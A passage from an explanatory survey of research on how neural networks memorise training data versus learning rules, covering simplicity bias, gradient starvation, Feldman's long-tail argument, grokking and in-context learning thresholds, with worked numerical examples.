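Each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1, and h ranges over the functions that the model can compute. R is 1 if, for every sequence of flips, some h matches it. A low R guarantees that accuracy on new data will be close to training accuracy, but a network that can fit random labels has an R close to 1, which gives no useful guarantee. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that if these networks could in effect compute only simple functions, their training and test errors would have to be similar, so random labels would cause many errors in training too.

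Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels for n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough. The Inception network had 16 times as many.

Regularisation doesn't explain the good results on true labels either, since the network lost only about three points without it. It can sometimes limit memorisation, though. AlexNet, for instance, failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay.

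The experiment shows that a network can memorise its whole training set, but not that it does so when the labels follow a pattern it could learn instead. After training on true labels, the same network recognised most new photos, which a lookup table could not have done. Something other than capacity must have led it to learn useful features.

### A preference for simple features

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions. Researchers first proposed it to explain why networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore more predictive features.

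One experiment used images with a handwritten digit above a photo. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck, so either half of the image was enough to tell the classes apart. Four kinds of network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photos between images did not change these networks' outputs, although a network trained on the photos alone got 95.4 percent right.

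In that experiment, the digit predicted the class as well as the photo did, so ignoring the photo did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs. In another experiment, the simple feature was less accurate. Each example was a list of numbers, one of which could predict the class 95 percent of the time with a single threshold. Each of the others could predict it perfectly, but a classifier needed six thresholds because the two classes alternated in seven bands along the number line.

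The networks got about 95 percent of new examples right. Their accuracy fell to 50 percent when the researchers shuffled the cue between examples, but shuffling all the harder features had no effect. When the training data didn't contain the cue, the same kinds of network learned the harder features and reached 100 percent. Adding an easy cue therefore made them less accurate even on new data from the same source as the training data. Trying many training settings did not fix this.

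The networks also got 98 to 99.9 percent of the training examples right. The cue could account for only 95 percent, and the networks weren't using the harder features, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

These datasets are artificial because it is hard to say what counts as a separate feature in a real photo. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, which defines the bias more rigorously for one simple type of network. The bias is often less extreme on more realistic images. For instance, the networks trained on Waterbirds did not rely on the background alone.

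### A classifier with two features

A small example shows why training turns to an easy cue first. Suppose a classifier has to tell camels (y = +1) from cows (y = −1) using two numbers. The first, x₁, describes the background and is +5 for sand and −5 for grass. It matches the animal in 95 percent of the training photos. The second, x₂, describes the animal's shape, is +1 or −1, and always matches. The classifier computes a score

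f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "camel" if the score is positive. The background is the easier feature because its numbers are larger, so a small change in its weight has a large effect on the score.

The loss for each photo is log(1 + e^(−yf)). At every step, gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight by a small multiple of the average of

p × y × x, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

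and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every photo. The average push on w₁ is then 0.5 × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25, and the push on w₂ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Shape is the better predictor, but the background's weight grows 4.5 times as fast. Since the background's numbers are also five times as large, its effect on the score grows 22.5 times as fast. If each step moves the weights by a tenth of the push, training goes like this:

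| Steps | Effect of background on score (5w₁) | Effect of shape (w₂) | Push on w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| about 240 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.05 |

After ten training steps, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of only about 0.06 on the 95 percent of photos with the usual background. These photos now contribute very little to the gradient for either weight, and the gradient for w₂ has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Each photo with an unusual background still contributes strongly, but these make up only 5 percent of the photos.

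For roughly the first 240 steps, the background has a larger effect than the shape and decides every answer. During this period, accuracy is 95 percent on the training data, 50 percent when the background is unrelated to the animal, and 5 percent, far worse than guessing, when the backgrounds are reversed so that most camels stand on grass. Further training solves the problem in this example because only the shape can correct the remaining errors. The weight on the shape slowly catches up, and accuracy then reaches 100 percent whatever the background.

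### Gradient starvation

The fading push on the second feature is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂ be the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

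dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making the first feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the second. They proved that this happens with the most common loss for classification when the two features overlap in the examples and the first is stronger. The proof covers two classes, two features and extremely wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their weights.

In one thought experiment, a chess book has red arrows marking the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by learning to play chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess, although the book still contains everything needed to do so.

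Pezeshki and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 80 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1 percent in training and 23.7 percent in the test. With grey digits it scored 73.0 percent in the test, so it could learn the shapes.

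This result has another cause besides starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them, while colour predicted about 85 percent in training. Relying on colour therefore reduced the training loss more than relying on shape, so even a network with no preference for simplicity would have favoured colour. Even colour and shape together could not have raised training accuracy above about 85 percent, so the network must also have memorised some examples.

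Gradient starvation can also help when the strong feature is still reliable in the test data, because ignoring weaker features keeps the network from learning coincidences in the training data.

### When the network can store the exceptions

In the camel example, the classifier eventually had to learn the shape to classify the unusual photos correctly. But real photos contain many other details, such as a particular cloud or fence, that a network can use to recognise individual examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a network can do this. The classifier in the study was given a strong cue that was right 90 percent of the time in training, a weaker feature that was always right, and, in one version, random numbers that differed between examples.

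Without the random numbers, the classifier relied on the cue at first and later switched to the reliable feature, as in the camel example. With them, it memorised the exceptions instead. The training loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed it to learn the reliable feature, and it kept failing on new exceptions.

Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. As the training data grows, the classifier gets every training example right but follows the cue on almost every new one. The cue can be right as little as 50.1 percent of the time, but the proof requires it to be strong compared with the random numbers, and there must be enough random numbers to tell the examples apart.

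A network can therefore rely on a shortcut for most training examples and memorise the exceptions, as the Waterbirds networks probably do. Perfect training accuracy can then hide the shortcut, because the network no longer makes the errors on those exceptions that would have revealed it.

### Why storing examples can be useful

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to store exceptions to reach the best possible accuracy on new data. Many categories consist of a few common kinds and many rare ones. In a training set of bird photos, for instance, some combinations of species and angle appear only once.

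Suppose a set of 50,000 photos has a single picture of a bird seen from directly below. If such views make up about 1 in 50,000 photos, remembering this one will help with others like it. If they make up one in a billion, remembering it will almost never matter. One picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner's best policy is to store it. The same reasoning favours storing some photos with wrong labels, provided most labels are right.

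Feldman calculates what it costs not to store them:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind and n is the number of training examples. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once.

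In one of Feldman's examples, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the training examples are one-offs, meaning the only example of their kind, and τ is 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the classes of the one-offs gets a tenth of them right. Not storing the one-offs therefore raises the error by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07, or seven percentage points, above the best possible error of about 15 percent.

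To measure memorisation, Feldman compares a training algorithm A with and without a given example. For the i-th example in a training set S, the memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S
− Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], with h trained on S without example i

The probabilities come from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 95 percent of networks trained with a photo label it correctly, but only 20 percent of those trained without it do, the photo's score is 0.75. An ordinary photo of a common kind has a score near zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other photos.

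The argument assumes that a learner can't predict well on a kind of example until it has seen one, and that memorising that one helps it predict others of the same kind. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, and memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

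### Testing the long-tail argument

Calculating the score directly would mean retraining the network many times without each example, which would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced this to thousands of runs by training each network on a random 70 percent of the data. For every example, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

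On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training photos had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these photos lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised photos were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and photos with wrong labels.

The researchers used the same networks to measure which training photos affected which test photos. In CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos in 100 categories, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised accuracy on a test photo of the same category by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test photos, 774 of which were paired with only one training photo. When the researchers removed the training photos in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test photos fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, while accuracy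 on the whole test set fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on those 888 photos, as the long-tail argument predicts.

Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the data. In the pairs with the strongest effects, above 40 points, the two photos were almost always near duplicates or came from the same series. This contamination would not help with new photos. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar objects in photos that were not from the same series.

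*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the argument on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts the results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

### Rules and facts in the same model

Feldman treats memorisation as a way to do better on new data. But some things are worth memorising for their own sake, such as the capital of France or the past tense of "go". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse when a learner can store such facts and also learn a rule.

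In their model, each of n training inputs is a list of d random numbers. A share 1 − ε of the labels follow a rule:

y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

The rule multiplies each input number by a fixed weight in w⋆, adds up the results and takes the sign. The remaining share ε of the labels are coin flips, which stand for facts. The learner doesn't know w⋆ or which labels are random. It has two kinds of error:

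- The memorisation error is the share of random training labels that the learner gets wrong.
- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule.

A learner that used only the rule would have a generalisation error of zero, but its memorisation error would be 50 percent because the coin flips don't depend on the rule. A lookup table would reproduce the coin flips it had stored but would fail to generalise to new examples.

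Farné and colleagues calculated both errors for very large n and d. A linear classifier, which has the same form as the rule, never achieved low error on both the rule and the random labels. Stronger regularisation made it follow the rule more closely, up to a point, but fit fewer of the random labels.

Models with excess capacity did much better. The researchers studied kernel methods, which work with a very large number of fixed nonlinear features of the input. Two numbers determine how such a model performs on this task. The first, μ₁, measures the linear part of its features, which can represent the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the nonlinear part, which can store exceptions without disturbing the rule much. For one common loss, the best amount of regularisation is

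λ = max{ μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², 0 }

If the nonlinear part is too small, the model needs regularisation to learn the rule well, which makes it lose some facts. If the nonlinear part is too large, the model stores every fact but learns the rule less well. When the expression first reaches zero, the model can do both as well as any kernel method with this loss. For ε = 0.1, this happens when μ₁ and μ⋆ are almost equal. For ε = 0.5, μ⋆ has to be about 2.3 times as large as μ₁, because there are more facts to store.

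With 10 percent random labels and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, a model with the right balance stores every fact and has a generalisation error of 20.8 percent. The lowest error any method could reach is 20.1 percent. The gap matters more with a lot of data, because halving the error takes about four times as much data for these kernel methods but only twice as much for the best possible method.

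#### Cats, dogs and cars with random labels

These calculations use fixed features, whereas ordinary networks learn their own, so Farné and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 6,144 photos from CIFAR-10. Cats had the label +1, dogs had −1, and 1,228 photos of cars had random labels. After training each network, they froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation.

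The last layer of an untrained two-layer network could store the random labels of all the cars, but it got many of them wrong at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. Training this network reduced both kinds of error but did not completely remove the conflict between them. In a trained four-layer network, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs also reproduced every car's random label.

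The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't explain how training produces such features, or show that the extra layers are responsible. The photos also make the task easier in one respect, because all the random labels belong to cars and a network can tell facts from rule examples by the image alone. In the mathematical model, the two kinds of input look the same. A mix of randomly labelled cats and dogs would match the model more closely.

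### Differences from large language models

The image networks in these studies have more weights than training examples and go through the same data many times. The Inception network had about 33 weights per photo, and the four-layer network went through its photos 800 times. A language model with 100 billion weights might train on 10 trillion tokens, or 100 tokens per weight, and see most passages only once or a few times. The classifier in Bayat and colleagues' experiment memorised the exceptions, which removed the pressure to learn a rule. A language model can't always do this because it can't store everything, but it still can for text that appears often, such as popular benchmark questions.

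The theory also assumes that each example has one label from a short list. A language model instead predicts a probability for every possible next token, and many continuations may be reasonable. Several abilities can help predict the same text, because a worked solution contains facts, grammar and arithmetic. A cue that reveals the final answer may not help much in predicting the steps before it, so the model can keep learning from those steps after it has learned to use the cue.

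In Feldman's base model, the learner cannot predict many of the rare cases from other examples. But a language model can often work out part of a rare case from related text, for example when a sum it has never seen uses familiar digits and carries. Whether it learns the rule before or after it memorises the examples depends on the task and the data.

Simplicity is harder to define for a reasoning model. Shah and colleagues measure it by counting the pieces of a decision boundary, which works for a network that answers in one step. A model that writes out its working can split a difficult rule into easy steps. For example, adding two long numbers is complicated as a single function, but each column only requires adding two digits and a carry.

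## Training small models where the rule is known

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about what a model has seen and learned by inventing the task themselves. They choose a rule, have a program generate the examples, and usually train a small network from scratch. Because they know the rule and have every training example, they can count how often the network follows the rule on new items and how often it copies a training example.

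### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in tables like the one for addition modulo 5. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with about 400,000 weights. One table was for division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

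The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This delayed jump is called grokking. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay before the networks got held-out entries right was longest when there was barely enough training data. For a table of permutations (ways to reorder five objects), the networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the entries. In that range, each 1 percent cut in the training data made the typical delay 40 to 50 percent longer, so five cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out entries rose closer together. For some tables, the networks only memorised the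 training entries. This happened with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when they trained on 95 percent of the table.

Grokking also occurs outside these tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in simpler methods such as linear regression, and could cause it by adding irrelevant numbers to the inputs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also found ways to remove it from arithmetic tasks, so learning a rule does not require a long delay.

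### Why a network might give up its stored answers

A network that already gets every training item right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay provides one. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = average error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The average error keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100 percent, because it also depends on how confident the right answers are. More confidence usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises.

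Suppose the network contains two circuits, or parts that each compute an answer. One stores the training items and the other applies the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches a given confidence with smaller weights. If the network learns the storing circuit first but the rule circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by slowly shifting weight from the storing circuit to the rule circuit. Accuracy on new items then jumps long after the network has fitted the training items.

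Storing more items takes larger weights, while the rule needs weights of the same size however many items there are. As a simplified example, suppose each stored item adds 1 to the penalty and the rule adds 2,000. Storing 500 training items then adds less to the penalty than the rule does, and storing 5,000 adds more. Varma and colleagues call the number of items at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

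To test the assumption about weight size, researchers trained some networks on random labels, which forces them to memorise, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the rule. The task was addition modulo 113, for which other researchers had already identified the circuit that computes the rule. As the amount of data grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, and the others did not.

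The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule would lose it if training continued on fewer items than the critical size, an effect nobody had reported. The researchers observed this effect and call it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from 100 percent to near zero once the remaining dataset was small enough, and the size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as predicted. The network already got all the remaining items right, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule.

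Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of roughly this size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, such as 83 percent, on new items. This is weaker evidence, since the result is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it.

The main gap in the explanation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, which took nearly a million steps. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. They also point out that a sharp jump requires two separate solutions with nothing in between. A language model needs many abilities at once and may learn them at different speeds.

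### Fitting examples and learning the rule together

Grokking can give the impression that a network has to finish memorising before it learns the rule. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found that the two can proceed together. They trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch method, which biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The network gets two strings of five letters and has to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores. Apart from the border, each cell follows from its neighbours:

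M(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5 }

where s is 5 if the i-th letter of one string matches the j-th letter of the other, and −4 if it doesn't. An answer counts as right only if the whole table is right.

The researchers then attached four random binary digits to each table. No rule predicts these digits, so the network can only memorise them, and its accuracy on them shows roughly how fast it can store individual examples. When the network first began to get new tables right, the three accuracies approximately satisfied

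accuracy on training tables ≈ accuracy on new tables + accuracy on random digits

For instance, if the network got 30 percent of new tables and 20 percent of the random digits right, it would get about 50 percent of its training tables right. We would expect this if a partly learned rule accounts for some of the training tables and memorisation for others. However, the match holds only early in training, and learning the digits is a separate task, so we can't tell from them which tables the network memorised.

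A partly learned rule can also make the training set easier to fit. Over some range of dataset sizes, adding examples reduced the number of steps the network needed to get 98 percent of its training tables right. But beyond a certain size, adding more data made the network take longer to reach the same accuracy on new tables. With three-digit multiplication, So and colleagues saw no such slowdown.

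The researchers looked for the cause in a simpler task called Rule 90, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Across all possible rows, knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the new value. In a small sample, though, one neighbour will by chance be a slightly useful cue, and such cues fade as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately added these cues to the training data, the networks learned sooner to predict rows without them. A cue that could have become a shortcut seems to have helped the networks find the rule. The researchers suggest that the same thing happens with the DNA tables, but they tested this only on Rule 90.

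### Two times in one training run

A network can also learn the rule first and start copying later. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured when each happens in networks that generate images. Each image has 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels. Every group must contain an even number of black pixels, a condition called even parity. For G = 3, a group can have either zero or two black pixels.

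Copying and rule use are easy to tell apart here. With groups of three, about 16.8 million images satisfy the rule, and the standard training set contains 4,096 of them. A network that drew valid images at random would reproduce a training image once in 4,096 attempts on average, and one that coloured pixels at random would produce a valid image equally rarely.

Most of the networks were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. Wang and colleagues recorded two times for each training run:

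- The rule time is the first step at which more than 90 percent of the generated images reliably satisfy the rule.
- The memorisation time is the first step at which more than 10 percent of them are reliably exact copies of training images.

Between these times, the network mostly produces new, valid images. The rule time rose about tenfold with each extra pixel in a group, from about 1,000 steps for G = 2 to 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. With groups of nine or more pixels, no network learned the rule within a million steps.

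The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule. It grew with the number of training images N, and for the standard network it was approximately

memorisation time ≈ 35 × N^1.14

For N = 4,096, or 2¹², N^1.14 is 2^13.68, or about 13,100. Multiplying by 35 gives about 459,000 steps. At 256 images per step, the network has by then trained on each image almost 29,000 times. Doubling N to 8,192 images multiplies the number of steps by 2^1.14, or about 2.2, to about 1,012,000.

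More data can therefore leave enough time for a harder rule. The table compares the formula's predictions with what happened for groups of six:

| Training images | Predicted memorisation time, in steps | Rule learned for G = 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 | no |
| 2,048 | 208,000 | no |
| 4,096 | 459,000 | yes, but not reliably |
| 8,192 | 1,012,000 | yes |
| 16,384 | 2,230,000 | yes |

The network learned the rule before it began copying only when it had more than 2,048 images. The tenfold delay per pixel holds only for the smallest groups. If it continued up to G = 6, learning the rule would take ten million steps, but the networks that learned it did so within one million.

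Larger networks learned the rule and memorised sooner, so the time between the two didn't necessarily grow. The researchers also trained GPT-style networks, which produce pixels one after another, like words in a text. These also learned the rule and memorised at two separate times, but both came much sooner. Their memorisation time was about 2.1 × N^0.97 steps for N images, or roughly 6,700 steps for 4,096 images.

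How hard a rule is to learn depends on more than the number of pixels it involves. Networks learned to draw images with a fixed total number of black pixels about as quickly as they learned parity in groups of two or three, although the total depends on all 36 pixels. When the total is fixed, each black pixel makes the next pixel a little less likely to be black. Parity has no partial cues of this kind, which also helped with Rule 90, because you learn nothing about the last pixel in a group until you know all the others.

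The network in this experiment could have appeared to learn the rule by memorising valid groups of pixels and combining them freely, without working out whether a number is even. There are only four valid groups of three pixels and 32 valid groups of six, and a training set of 4,096 images contains 24,576 groups of six. Wang and colleagues also find that the new images mostly recombine groups from the training data. Keeping some valid groups out of the training data would help to show whether the network learned parity or stored a list of patterns.

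In these experiments, the networks learned the easier rules before they had trained on the images often enough to copy them. This is the reverse of grokking, where the stored answers come first. The networks also trained without weight decay, which in Varma and colleagues' account shifts a network from stored answers to the rule.

### Recalling a task or working it out

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model may recognise a task from its training data, or it may work out a new one from the examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the difference using a task for which both strategies have exact formulas.

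Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gives up to 16 examples of inputs x with outputs

y = w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

and the model has to predict the output for the next input. During training, it meets only M different lists w, but always with new inputs and new noise. In testing, it also gets lists that were not in the training data.

Suppose that w is a single number, that the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 4, and that the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The true value is 2. The best strategy for the training tasks weights each known w by how well it fits the examples:

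weight of w ∝ exp( −Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The squared errors add up to 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4, so nearly all the weight goes to w = 1. For x = 3, this strategy predicts 3. The other strategy, ridge regression, estimates w from the examples alone:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.9

It predicts 5.7, close to the true value of 6.

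With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers did as well on familiar tasks as a strategy of recalling the training tasks, but did poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they came closer to ridge regression. The clearest change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Longer training on the same tasks brought the model closer to recalling them when there were fewer tasks than this, but closer to ridge regression when there were more, even though recalling the tasks would have given a lower training loss.

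So adding data without adding variety could make the model worse at new tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it. For lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible lists. Raventós and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as a separate task in ordinary text, so their threshold can't be converted into an amount of text.

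#### Two thresholds instead of one

A later study, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), found two thresholds with different causes. It used sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. A fixed table of such probabilities is called a Markov chain. A transformer can predict the next symbol by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities.

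| Training chains | What the transformer learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorises the chains and never learns to count pairs of symbols. |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns to count pairs, then eventually replaces this with memorised chains. |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns to count pairs and keeps doing so. |

The lower threshold results from a race between the two strategies. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while learning to count pairs takes about the same time for any number of chains above the threshold. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how quickly the network learned each strategy. When they slowed learning in the circuit that counts pairs, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold. With 94 chains, networks that differed only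 in their random seed either learned to count pairs fairly early or didn't learn to at all.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long it took before memorisation replaced counting, and a second method suggests about 5,000. Such a limit would fit Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger networks can need more tasks before they generalise.

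In the middle range, a network could pass a test on new chains during training and fail the same test later, even though the training data hasn't changed.

### Knights and knaves

The rule can also be known when the model is large and pretrained. In a knights and knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. So he is a knave, and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer is reversed. Ben can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true. So he is a knight, and Ann is a knave.

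Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight people, edits them and calculates the new answers. They measured memorisation as

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also gets right after an edit. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, and still solves 500 of those after the edit, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 500/900) = 0.4.

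A model that makes random errors also gets a positive score without having memorised anything. If it solves original and edited puzzles with the same probability p, independently, its score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If the edits don't make the puzzles harder, scores well above 0.25 need an explanation other than random errors.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles of one size. For some sizes, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all its training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and higher when the logic was edited than when the wording was changed, as we would expect if the models had stored answers.

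One edit swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. The models then got almost nothing right, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. This result is weaker evidence that the models memorised puzzles, because they may have relied on the usual meaning of "knight". The edit resembles the tasks with a changed rule, such as addition in base nine.

The models also became better at puzzles they had not trained on. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes too. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them with only the final answers, it solved 52 percent of new ones, compared with the one in 256 expected from guessing.

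Memorisation and skill rose together during training. The formula for the memorisation score helps explain this, because it multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after an edit. Suppose a model first solves 30 percent of its training puzzles and fails on 80 percent of those after an edit, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 95 percent and fails on 50 percent of those after the edit, for a score of 0.475. The score has nearly doubled, but the model now solves both versions of 47.5 percent of the puzzles, up from 6 percent. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama3-8B, whose memorisation score rose as it became more consistent on the puzzles it solved.

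They also fine-tuned models on answers that each mislabelled at least one person in the puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, which memorised answers can't explain. The researchers suggest that it learned from the labels that were still right. This explanation is doubtful if each possible number of wrong labels was equally likely, because fewer than half of the labels would then have been right on average. GPT-4o-mini improved only when at most half of the answers were wrong.

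### Step-by-step reasoning with letters

Reasoning models write out their working. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined whether this helps with unfamiliar problems. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

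On familiar combinations, the models got everything right. The next table shows what happened with new combinations of familiar operations (percent correct):

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
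| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the training data always had a rotation after an initial shift. A model could learn that "rotate" comes second whenever "shift" comes first, without using the second instruction. Given ABCD, it would correctly write BCDA first, but then write OPQN instead of CDAB. The second row has the same gap in its training data. Zhao and colleagues found that the models did fall back on the most similar combination from their training data.

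In the last two rows, the models performed the operations in the order used in training, so the intermediate string was wrong. The answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a model trained only on correct working, which sometimes wrote invalid working alongside a correct solution. Correct answers alone are therefore weak evidence that the written steps are sound.

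After training on strings of four letters, the models also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to return to four. When the test included an operation that was absent from the training data, they got nothing right. That result is not very informative, because a model trained from scratch has no information about what the new operation does.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the average loss in use, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

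test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

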